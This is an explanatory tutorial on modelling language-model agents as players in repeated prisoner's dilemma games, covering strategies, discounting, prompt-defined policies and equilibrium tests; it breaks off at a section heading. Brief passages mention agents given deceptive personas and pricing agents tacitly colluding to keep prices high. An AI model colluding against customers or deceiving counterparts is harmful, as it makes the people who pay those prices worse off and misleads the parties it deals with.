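# Formal models of repeated games played by language model agents

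## What a repeated game is and why language model agents are studied in one

A repeated game is a game that the same players play many times, knowing what everyone did in the earlier rounds. Game theorists use it to study parties who could gain by exploiting one another but expect to meet again, such as rival firms, or a shopkeeper and a regular customer. Players can reward or punish one another for what they did in earlier rounds, so a choice that would be foolish in a single game can make sense in a repeated one. Researchers now also study language models as players, because people have begun to use them for some of the buying, pricing and bargaining that the same parties do repeatedly with one another.

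### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The stage game is the game that the players repeat. It consists of the players, the actions available to each, and a table of payoffs. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name.

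The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives a version that is closer to the work that software agents do. Two construction firms bid for the same municipal contracts. Each can cooperate with the other by bidding high or defect by undercutting it. The table lists the row firm's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

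If the other firm bids high, a firm earns 5 by undercutting it and 3 by also bidding high. If the other firm undercuts, a firm earns 1 by undercutting too and 0 by bidding high. Defection (undercutting) earns more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation (bidding high). Both firms therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. To choose defection, each firm needs to know only its own payoffs, not how the other firm thinks.

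Over many rounds, steady cooperation also earns more than taking turns exploiting each other, because cooperation gives each player 3 per round, while alternating between 5 and 0 gives an average of 2.5. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, use the same four payoffs, which Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments of the early 1980s.

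"Cooperation" here is only the name of a move, and it means cooperation between the players. It is bad for the city, which pays for the two high bids and would prefer that the players compete on price.

### Histories, strategies and discounted payoffs

If the firms meet every quarter, each quarter is one round of the game. A history is the record of all actions both players took in earlier rounds. It is empty before the first round. There are four possible histories after one round, sixteen after two, and 4¹⁰, a little over a million, after ten.

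A strategy is a rule that gives a probability for each action after every possible history. *Repeated Games* rejects a plan as invalid if it leaves out even one possible history, including one the plan would never lead to. Every history must be covered because whether a player gains by departing from a plan depends on what the opponent would do after the departure.

Repeated games have too many strategies to list. In a three-round game, a player might face 21 histories, counting the empty one, so even a player who never randomises has 2²¹ strategies to choose from, about two million. Much of the theory therefore concentrates on memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe such a strategy completely, one for the first round and one for each of the four outcomes the previous round could have had.

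To compare strategies, one needs a single number for a whole stream of payoffs. Let u₁ be a player's payoff in the first round, u₂ in the second, and so on, and let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of the next round relative to this one. The player's normalised discounted payoff is

U = (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

or the expected value of that sum if anyone randomises. The factor (1 − δ) in front puts the result on the scale of the stage game, so that a player who earns 3 in every round has a payoff of exactly 3. As an example, take a firm that always undercuts, facing one that bids high until the first undercut and bids low for ever after. The first firm earns 5 once and then 1 in every round, which comes to 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. The second earns 0 once and then 1 in every round, which comes to δ. At δ = 0.9 the two payoffs are 1.4 and 0.9, and steady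 cooperation would have given each firm 3.

The discount factor δ can measure impatience, so that a point next round is worth δ of a point now. It can also be the probability that another round follows. In that case, the game ends after each round with probability 1 − δ, called the stopping probability, and lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is ten rounds at δ = 0.9 and a hundred at δ = 0.99. Both interpretations lead to the same formula because the probability of reaching a round equals the weight an impatient player gives it, which is δ² for the third round.

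The second reading is usually more natural for language models, because a prompt can state the chance that the game stops, while it is hard to say what impatience would be in a model. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between models, uses the equivalence to avoid the noise of games that end at random. It runs every game for 15 rounds and weights each round's payoff by the chance of reaching that round, which introduces an error of at most 4.2% of the range of stage payoffs.

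### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

If both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, each will defect in round ten, whatever has happened before, because no later round follows and they face the stage game on its own. In round nine, their choices can't affect what happens in round ten, so neither player can be rewarded or punished for them, and both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. It rules out cooperation throughout the game, including in the opening rounds, when the players had the most to gain from it.

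Backward induction's prediction of defection is firm for round ten but rather shaky for round one. Pal and colleagues point out that defecting in a known final round is best whatever a player believes about the opponent. Defecting in round nine requires the belief that the opponent will defect in round ten regardless, and defecting in round one requires a chain of nine such expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a more awkward problem, which is that after eight rounds of unbroken cooperation the argument still requires each player to expect the other to defect next. Even a slight doubt about whether the partner follows the argument can make early cooperation worthwhile. In long games of fixed length, people mostly cooperate about as much as in open-ended ones until the last few rounds.

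An upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to start the unravelling, provided both players know it. A shopkeeper and a customer can be sure that they will not deal with each other more than a trillion times, and in principle even that limit is enough. A constant stopping probability avoids the problem because it sets no limit. At δ = 0.9, the chance of playing more than a thousand rounds is below one in 10⁴⁵, but it is not zero, and in every round the players reach, the expected number of remaining rounds is the same as it was at the start.

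The wording of the prompt determines which of these games a language model is playing. The prompts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) state "round 1 of 10", so backward induction applies. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also used games of fixed length, 15 rounds each, but its prompts showed only the number of the current round. Had the models known the length, theory would have predicted defection throughout. Because they did not, the paper treats the game as one of unknown length, in which conditional cooperation can be rational if a player thinks further rounds are likely enough. An experimenter who overlooks this may mistake sensible play for a failure of reasoning. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, an early study of the subject, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025)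 likewise acknowledge that defection can be optimal in their prisoner's dilemma when the number of rounds is known.

### Six standard strategies

Six memory-one strategies are common reference points in this literature. The table gives each strategy's probability of cooperating in each situation, following the definitions that Pal and colleagues collect. C stands for cooperate and D for defect. The player's own action comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

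| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GRIM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move. GRIM, short for grim trigger, cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. It needs only one round of memory, because once a player starts defecting, every later round ends in DC or DD, and both lead to another defection. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one; Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, count payoffs of 5 and 3 as wins and 1 and 0 as losses. Forgiver defects once after being exploited and then offers cooperation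 again. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) named it in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, while studying a version of the game where players take turns.

The last four rows have the same first three entries. They differ only in what a player does after defecting, and together they cover every combination of entries in the last two columns. As long as both sides cooperate, an observer could not distinguish these four strategies from each other or from always cooperate.

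The differences come out against a persistent defector. A player using tit-for-tat or GRIM cooperates once and then defects for good, which is worth 0.9 at δ = 0.9. A player using Forgiver or win-stay lose-shift cooperates again in every second round, loses each time, and ends up with about 0.47. They come out differently again when two copies of one strategy meet and one of them defects by accident:

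- Two GRIM players never cooperate again.
- Two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and so, despite the name, do two Forgivers when both move at once.
- Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation.

### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) notes that always defecting remains an equilibrium however many times the game repeats, because neither player gains by cooperating alone. When δ is high enough, cooperative equilibria also exist.

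The definition of Nash equilibrium has a weakness in repeated games because it tests strategies only along the path that play actually takes. If two players both use tit-for-tat and δ is 0.9, neither can gain by deviating, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But if one of them defects by mistake, tit-for-tat requires the other to retaliate, which earns the retaliator payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 2.63. Ignoring the defection would restore mutual cooperation, worth 3, so the retaliator would do better not to carry out the threat that sustains cooperation.

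Subgame perfect equilibrium requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that the strategies themselves never produce. Tit-for-tat against itself does not meet this requirement at δ = 0.9. Backward induction shows that in the ten-round game with a known end, the only strategies that meet it are those that defect after every history.

Measured behaviour is seldom an exact equilibrium, so analysts also use the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own strategy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that an ε-equilibrium may still be far from every exact equilibrium, and that its payoffs may differ from all exact equilibrium payoffs by much more than ε.

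### Language models as players

A language model takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. To turn the model into a player, a program writes the rules and the record of past rounds into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and reads an action from the reply. The prompt that Pal and colleagues use is little more than a dozen lines long. They name the two options L and R, state the points for each combination in words, report what both sides chose in the previous round, and ask for a single character. In such a setup, the model's only information about earlier rounds is what the program includes in its context, the text it receives with each request.

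A language model's output is a sample, so the same prompt can yield L on one occasion and R on another. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, concludes that such an agent has a distribution over choices and does not simply pick the best one. In game theory, a rule that assigns a distribution over actions to every history is called a strategy. Because models are poor at randomising on purpose, Tewolde and colleagues instead have the model state its probabilities and then draw the action themselves.

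Repeated play matters because these agents act for different people. Kang describes agents that search, compare and buy on behalf of consumers, and notes that in pricing, promotion, bidding and negotiation, each agent's payoff depends on how the others behave over time. Sharing a common resource has the same structure. Tewolde and colleagues report that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, so any cooperation has to come from something added to the single round, and repetition is the oldest such addition. The resulting cooperation can be unwelcome, as when two pricing agents learn to keep their prices high, which counts as cooperation in the payoff table but makes their customers pay more.

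Researchers disagree about how much an equilibrium test can show about such agents. Kang treats Nash equilibrium as the natural benchmark for a stable market and considers it a game-theoretic failure when agents never approach it. Garrido-Merchán argues that the fact that two agents have reached an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma "conveys almost nothing", because patient players can sustain nearly any mixture of cooperation and exploitation in equilibrium. The two positions are compatible, since failing the test shows that at least one player could do better by changing strategy alone, but passing it doesn't show which of many equilibria the agents are in, and therefore who gains.

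Analysing a language model agent means specifying it fully enough to count as a strategy, computing that strategy's payoff, measuring the strategy a real model follows, and testing whether the result is an equilibrium. The analysis then extends to the people who choose the agents' prompts, who may take one another's choices into account. It also covers players that run on the same model, and so cannot vary their behaviour independently, and asks whether agents that adjust to what they have seen learn to play an equilibrium.

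## Writing a prompted language model as a strategy

A strategy assigns a probability to each action after every possible history, while a language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. To get from one to the other, an analyst has to fix everything that comes between the record of play and the action. The result is a prompted policy:

σ(a | h) = the probability that model M, given prompt x and the text ρ(h), produces output that the parser ψ reads as action a.

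Here h is the history, ρ (the rendering) is the program's way of writing h as text, and ψ is the rule that turns a reply into an action. The definition also fixes the sampling settings, which control how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, define an agent in nearly the same way, by its model, sampling settings, prompt template and parser, but they count the rendering as part of the environment. In a repeated game it makes more sense to count it as part of the agent, because whoever builds the agent usually decides what the model reads.

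Even a seemingly technical change to any of these parts can change the strategy. The behavioural experiments in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) format each prompt with the model's chat template, which marks who is speaking. The paper's analysis of the model's internal workings uses a prompt with the same structure, but as plain text. Under the definition these are two policies, so a finding about one can't be assumed to hold for the other without checking that they behave alike.

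### From tokens to an action

A model computes the probability of a reply one token at a time. If c is everything in the context and the reply consists of the tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, then

P(reply | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × P(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂) × …

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, start from this product and restrict the reply to one token, so in their prisoner's dilemma the probability of cooperating is the probability of the token "C". An analyst who can see the model's output probabilities can read the strategy from them without playing a round.

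Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. The opponent never sees it and the game has no place for it, so the analyst sums over every piece of reasoning r that the model might have written:

σ(a | h) = Σ P(r | x, ρ(h)) × P(answer read as a | x, ρ(h), r).

A cooperation probability of 0.7 may therefore mean that 70% of the possible lines of reasoning end firmly in cooperation, with little doubt left at the final token. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so in practice the analyst sends the same prompt many times and counts the answers. This is slow, and the analyst must repeat it for every history of interest. For a probability near one half, Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, puts the 95% margin of error at about nine percentage points with 120 replies and 4.5 with 480.

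The parser can be very simple. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) ask for a line that starts with "ACTION:" and contains one word. Some replies will contain no legal action, so the strategy also includes a recovery rule, such as a random move. Dilkes and colleagues require such a rule and let the parser return a special value when it finds no legal action.

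Suppose that after some history the model answers L (cooperate) with probability 0.72, R (defect) with probability 0.08, and something unusable with probability 0.20. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the prompt until the model gives a valid answer, which here would give a cooperation probability of 0.72/0.80 = 0.90. Replacing each unusable answer with a coin flip would give 0.82. Garcia Segura and colleagues penalize the player and leave the round out of both players' histories, which in effect adds a third action to the stage game. All three methods are workable, but repeating the prompt hides how often the model failed to answer, so the results should include the failure rate.

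Temperature rescales the token probabilities before the program draws a token. For a one-token choice between two options, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A model that plays L with probability 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) at T = 1 plays it with probability of about 0.99 at T = 0.5 and 0.75 at T = 2. At T = 0 only the most likely token remains and the strategy is deterministic, as in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6. If the model reasons before choosing, temperature acts on every token of the reasoning, and no simple formula gives its effect on the action.

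Temperature makes a model's choices vary, but it doesn't let the model control how much. Foster prompted six models to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise, and none did so reliably unaided. A tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 helped a great deal. Tewolde and colleagues instead have the model output its probabilities, which the parser returns as a distribution. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), the program computes the reward from the whole distribution. An agent that has a random-number tool or outputs probabilities may follow quite a different strategy from the same model answering with a letter.

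### Full, shortened and summarised histories

The prompt is the agent's only memory of earlier rounds. If the program writes out every round, the policy can in principle respond to anything that has happened. Nobody can measure such a policy completely, because the number of possible histories quadruples with each round. A common shortcut is to show only the last k rounds, which produces a finite-memory strategy if the prompt doesn't number the rounds. It takes (4ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/3 probabilities to describe this strategy completely, including those for the shorter histories at the start of a match. That is five for k = 1 (a memory-one strategy), 21 for k = 2, and about 1.4 million for k = 10, the window in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026). If the prompt also gives the current round number, as the one by Tirapongprasert and colleagues does, the agent may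 respond differently to the same recent rounds in round 12 and in round 25, so a complete description may need more probabilities.

A window makes some strategies impossible. An agent with a ten-round window can't forgive two defections and punish the third if they are far apart. It can still play GRIM, but only if the window includes its own moves. Otherwise, it starts cooperating again after its opponent has cooperated for ten rounds in a row.

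Real models can behave very differently with different windows. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one another with windows of 0 to 80 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with a two-round window and 20.6% with an 80-round window, so its cooperation rate has no definite value unless the window length is specified. In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, however, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every window length. Liu and colleagues also replaced the visible history with invented cooperative rounds while keeping the prompt's length the same. This restored much of the cooperation, so the models were responding to the content of the history and not only to its length.

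A program can also summarise the history. Garcia Segura and colleagues give one of their agents the latest round and a count of how often each outcome has occurred, in the form "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". After ten rounds there are 286 possible counts, compared with more than a million possible histories. Unlike a window of recent rounds, the count covers the whole game, but it loses the order of events. An opponent who defected early and then started cooperating can give the same count as one who cooperated early and has recently started defecting.

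*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) compares eight ways of describing past play to agents in a repeated game where they choose routes through a road network. The descriptions varied in whether they covered everyone's actions or only the agent's own, whether they reported payoffs or regret (how much more the best action would have earned), and whether they gave a full transcript or a summary. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium when the text was a summary, when it reported regret, and when it covered only the agent's own actions. Some of these descriptions contain different information, so a game theorist would expect them to produce different play. A difference in play is more troubling when the two descriptions contain the same information.

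### Private notes and personas

Some agents carry text they generated themselves from round to round. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), each agent rates how far it trusts the others after a round, and the program puts ratings such as "trust 2/5" into that agent's next planning prompt, which opponents can't see. The ratings give the agent a hidden state. Its action depends on them as well as on the public history, so it can behave differently in two matches with identical public histories if its ratings differ.

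An agent that writes notes to itself still has a strategy in the formal sense. Its probability of choosing an action after a given public history is an average over the notes it might hold, weighted by the probability of each note given that history. But entering the history into a fresh prompt isn't enough to find this strategy, because the prompt lacks the notes the agent would have written during play. A note can also carry information from round 3 to round 300, so a short window doesn't limit how far back the agent can remember.

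An experiment can introduce hidden state without anyone noticing. The full transcripts that Goodyear and colleagues tested include the agent's own earlier replies with their reasoning, so reasoning that would otherwise be discarded after each round continues to influence later ones. Tirapongprasert and colleagues instead have each agent write down its intended strategy before the first round and never show it the note again. The note may be good evidence of a plan, but it isn't hidden state because it can't affect any later action.

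The same experimenters also give each agent a persona (neutral, benevolent or deceptive) that lasts for the whole match and that the opponent can't see. Garrido-Merchán treats an agent's private standing instructions as a type, which in game theory means private information that a player holds when play begins. If a program picks the persona at random before the match, the agent randomises once and then follows one plan throughout. A single random draw over complete deterministic plans is called a mixed strategy. A behaviour strategy draws afresh at each decision, as a prompted policy does when its temperature is above zero. *States as Strings as Strategies* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as a function that takes a text and a random seed and returns a text. In these terms, a program plays a mixed strategy if it keeps one seed for the whole match and a behaviour strategy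 if it takes a new seed for every request.

Kuhn's theorem, from 1953, gives conditions under which the difference doesn't matter. If a player has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it has seen and done, then for every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that produces the same probabilities of play against any opponent, and the reverse also holds. For personas, the equivalent behaviour strategy is

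σ(a | h) = Σ P(persona | h) × σ_persona(a | h),

where P(persona | h) is the probability of each persona given the actions the agent has taken so far.

A random mixture of memory-one strategies may not itself be memory-one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to receive a tit-for-tat persona or one that always cooperates. In each pair below, the agent's own action comes first. After CC, CC, CD, the agent could still have either persona, so it cooperates with probability 1/2. After CD, CC, CD, it cooperates for certain, because it cooperated right after the first defection and tit-for-tat would not have done that. Both histories end in CD, so a memory-one strategy would cooperate with the same probability after each. An analyst who pools matches across personas and fits the five probabilities of a memory-one strategy to them will describe neither persona.

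A truncated history breaks the equivalence because the agent no longer has perfect recall. In the example, a single policy with a one-round window would see CD in both cases and could not respond differently. The reverse direction can also fail. Garrido-Merchán notes that the theorem assumes a player never meets the same decision point twice in one play, whereas a model with a short window and no round number receives identical prompts repeatedly. Take an agent that sees no history at all. If it flips a fair coin each round, it will cooperate and then defect in the first two rounds of a quarter of matches. If it instead draws one deterministic rule for the match, it repeats the same action throughout. Both agents cooperate half the time on average, but an opponent who observes their moves can exploit the difference in how they play within a match.

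### Whose discount factor, whose payoffs, which player

The chance of another round stated in the prompt need not match the game that is played. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tell their agents that there is a 70% chance of another round, but every match lasts 30 rounds. If the 70% were true, only about one match in 31,000 would get that far. We should use δ = 0.7 to judge whether the agents acted sensibly on what they knew, but the average over 30 rounds to report what they earned. These measures can differ widely. Ignoring the random errors the experiment adds, always defecting against GRIM is worth 2.2 per round at δ = 0.7 and about 1.13 as a 30-round average. Liu and colleagues state a 99% chance and stop at 500 rounds, which is much closer to the game they describe, since the missing rounds would carry less than 1% of the total weight.

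An analyst can also assume a discount factor. Kang gives each agent a private one, which is reasonable in a theorem, but it remains an assumption about the agent until someone shows that the agent's choices fit that discount factor.

In principle, one can infer δ from those choices. Against GRIM, steady cooperation earns 3 and permanent defection earns 5 − 4δ, so cooperation is worthwhile when δ is at least 1/2. A model that knew it was facing GRIM, and that cooperated at a stated chance of 0.6 but not at 0.4, would be acting as if it accepted the stated number. If it cooperated even at 0.1, its choices alone wouldn't show whether it was ignoring the number or not trying to maximise points.

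A model may not pursue the payoffs written in its prompt. Foster's prompts list dollar prizes that nobody pays, and don't tell the model to maximise them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a prompt stating that all players want to maximise their points. This makes points a fairer measure of success, but doesn't guarantee that the model pursues them.

When an agent acts for a user, the natural payoffs are the user's, such as the profits of the firm it bids for. Gemp and colleagues point out that somebody has to construct these payoffs. A business deal has a price, but the modeller has to supply a payoff for a chat at the office water cooler. They suggest asking a language model to judge how content a participant is.

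One could instead infer the model's payoffs from its behaviour. If an agent values the other player's points as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to it, one-sided cooperation 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is the dominant action. An agent with a benevolent persona could be playing an equilibrium strategy in that game while losing badly in the original one. But some payoff table will fit almost any behaviour, so an equilibrium test reveals very little if the analyst infers the payoffs from the same choices the test is supposed to judge.

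There is a similar choice about who the player is. It could be the model, which produces the actions, the user, who writes the prompt and receives the earnings, or the provider, the company that trains the model and so determines how it tends to respond. The choice determines which deviations an equilibrium test considers. If the model is the player, the test compares its strategy with every possible rule on histories. A user can't install an arbitrary rule but can change the prompt, and *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines an equilibrium between prompts on that basis. A provider can retrain the model and change how many users' agents play at once. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that cooperation differs between providers, so a user's agent may be following a policy that the user had little part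 in choosing. A workable convention is to treat the prompted agent as the player and score it by the user's payoffs, which are represented by points in experiments.

### A complete example

Suppose that a program sends a model this text after a round in which the model's agent cooperated and the other player defected:

> You and another player each choose L or R at the same time. If you both choose L, you each get 3 points. If you both choose R, you each get 1 point. If you choose differently, the one who chose L gets 0 points and the one who chose R gets 5. After every round there is a 90% chance of another round. Try to earn as many points as you can over the whole game. In the previous round, you chose L and the other player chose R. Answer with L or R only.

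The formal description has nine parts, four for the game and five for the agent.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Players | Two agents, each reading the last round from its own side |
| Actions | C and D |
| Payoffs | 3, 0, 5 and 1, in points |
| Discount factor δ | 0.9, both in the prompt and in the program that ends the game |
| Model M | One fixed version, answering without reasoning |
| Prompt x | Every sentence except the one about the last round |
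| Rendering ρ | The sentence about the last round, or "This is the first round" |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, one token |
| Parser ψ | L means C, R means D; repeat the request after anything else |

Since the rendering shows one round and no round number, five texts cover every possible history. The reply is one token, so the analyst can read its probabilities directly. With invented numbers, the result might be this:

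| Last round | Token L | Token R | Anything else | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| CC | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| CD | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| DC | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| DD | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The last column is a memory-one strategy, an unreliable version of tit-for-tat. Those five numbers are enough to calculate how the agent will fare against another memory-one strategy without querying the model again.

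### When two texts of one history give different behaviour

If we swap the letters so that R means cooperate and L means defect, and change nothing else, the game and its histories stay the same. But the agent might cooperate after being exploited (CD) with probability 0.20 under the first labelling and 0.60 under the second. The model would then have no single probability of cooperating after CD, so σ(C | CD) would be defined only for a specified prompt text.

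To detect this, one sends each text many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and tests whether the agent's probability of cooperating is the same for both. If the agent cooperates in 20 of 100 replies to one text and 60 of 100 to the other, the chi-square statistic is 33.3, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

Foster ran this kind of test on a one-off game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by mismatching. Each decision came in twelve versions, which combined three pairs of letters as action labels, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both listing orders. The test rejected a common probability across the versions in 35 of 36 combinations of model, prize level, role and game. In one variant of the game, the model Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. Each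 action came first in half of the prompts, so the pooled data showed an even split and looked like perfect randomising.

An analyst who finds such a difference can restrict the claim to one text or have the program pick a labelling at random every round. With a random labelling every round, the average, 0.40 in the example, is the combined agent's probability of cooperating after CD. Picking the labelling once per match instead creates a mixed strategy, with the same complications as a random persona.

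Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small sample can miss a real difference. The test also has to cover each history separately. When Foster's models reasoned before answering, the order of the list mattered mainly where the payoffs made the two actions equally good. Two texts may therefore produce different behavior after a history where the choice is close, even if they produce the same behavior where it is easy.

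## Computing payoffs and testing a strategy for equilibrium

The unreliable tit-for-tat agent from the worked example cooperates with probability 0.90 in the first round and with probabilities 0.95, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.10 after CC, CD, DC and DD. Its opponent here uses strict tit-for-tat. Both strategies look only at the previous round, so the outcome of that round determines the probability of every outcome in the next. The sequence of outcomes is therefore a Markov chain with four states.

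### The payoff formula

Write p for the agent's cooperation probabilities and q for the opponent's. After CC, the chance of another CC is p_CC × q_CC. After CD, the chance of CC is p_CD × q_DC, because the opponent remembers the same round from its own side, as one in which it defected and the other player cooperated. Forgetting to swap these two entries is an easy mistake, and the wrong payoffs that result can look perfectly plausible. For the agent against tit-for-tat, the probabilities of the next outcome are:

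| Last round | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **CD** | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| **DC** | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| **DD** | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Let M be this matrix, v the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, here (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0), and u the agent's payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1). The outcome probabilities are v in round one, vM in round two, vM² in round three and so on. The discounted payoff is therefore

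U = (1 − δ) v (I + δM + δ²M² + …) u = (1 − δ) v (I − δM)⁻¹ u,

where I is the identity matrix. The infinite sum collapses into an inverse for the same reason that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x). LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026), in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, give the formula for any symmetric game with two actions. The opponent's payoff comes from the same calculation with the 0 and the 5 in u exchanged.

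At δ = 0.9, the part of the formula before u equals (0.695, 0.060, 0.085, 0.160), the shares of the four outcomes with early rounds weighted more heavily. Against tit-for-tat, the agent earns 2.67 and its opponent earns 2.55. The agent earns 2.44 against a copy of itself. Against a player who always defects, it earns 0.80 and the defector earns 1.79.

### Rare errors

Players may make errors, each doing the opposite of what it intended with a small probability e. To account for this, *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* replaces each cooperation probability p with (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), then applies the same formula. With a 1% error rate, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability 0.99 when it intends to cooperate and 0.01 when it intends to defect.

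Errors also remove the influence of the first move on long-run averages. Without errors, two players with deterministic strategies eventually repeat a loop of outcomes, and their opening moves can determine which loop. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that with errors, play settles into the same long-run distribution whatever the opening moves were.

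For two tit-for-tat players, that distribution is uniform over the four outcomes. After the first error, they take turns exploiting each other. The next error leads to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, with equal probability, and another error from either of those returns them to taking turns. In the long run, each outcome therefore occurs in a quarter of the rounds, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Making errors rarer delays this decline but does not change the long-run average.

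With a 1% error rate, two tit-for-tat players earn 2.25 only in very long matches. They earn 2.53 at δ = 0.99 and 2.90 at δ = 0.9, where a match lasts ten rounds on average and usually ends before the damage from errors has built up.

Other strategies differ in how well they recover from errors. Two win-stay lose-shift players average close to 3. Two Forgivers average 2.75, because the next slip by either of them ends the turn-taking and restores cooperation. Two GRIM players end up close to 1, since they can leave mutual defection only if both slip in the same round. Zagorsky and colleagues found that the order of moves changes this ranking. When players move alternately instead of simultaneously, win-stay lose-shift no longer corrects its errors, and two such players do badly.

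### Finding the best reply

Testing for equilibrium requires computing the most that a player could earn against a given opponent. If the opponent's strategy is fixed and has a finite memory, the opponent has a known number of states, and the player can find the best response without strategic reasoning. The player's problem is then a Markov decision process, which has one decision-maker and in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state.

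Garrido-Merchán works this out for an opponent who plays tit-for-tat. The only thing worth knowing is what the opponent will do next, so there are two states, "about to cooperate" and "about to defect". Let V_C and V_D be the best achievable payoffs from each, on the scale of one round. Then

V_C = the larger of 3(1 − δ) + δV_C and 5(1 − δ) + δV_D,
V_D = the larger of δV_C and (1 − δ) + δV_D.

Each line lists the option to cooperate first. At δ = 0.6, the solution is V_C = 3.125 and V_D = 1.875. The player's best response is to defect when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperate when it is about to defect. This earns 3.125, compared with 3 from steady cooperation.

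Computing the unreliable agent's payoffs requires four states and a starting point. At δ = 0.9, the best reply to the agent is unconditional cooperation, which earns 2.76 a round, while a copy of the agent earns 2.44. Switching to unconditional cooperation therefore gains 0.32 a round, so the agent is not in equilibrium with itself. An agent fails a Nash test if any change of strategy is profitable, so failure can mean that the agent punishes too readily for its own good, not just that it can be exploited.

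A player gains nothing here by remembering more than its opponent, because what the opponent has forgotten can't affect its next move. LaPorte and colleagues cite the general result, which means that a pair of memory-one strategies can be tested by trying only the 32 deterministic memory-one strategies as replies. Trying every candidate soon becomes impractical with longer memories, since there are about two million deterministic strategies with a two-round memory. But the decision process for a two-round memory has only 21 states, and a computer can handle even the 1.4 million states of a ten-round window. With a real model, the difficulty is learning how it responds in all those states.

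The method assumes that the opponent stays fixed. If the opponent keeps private notes, the player must also track the probabilities of what those notes might contain.

### One departure at a time

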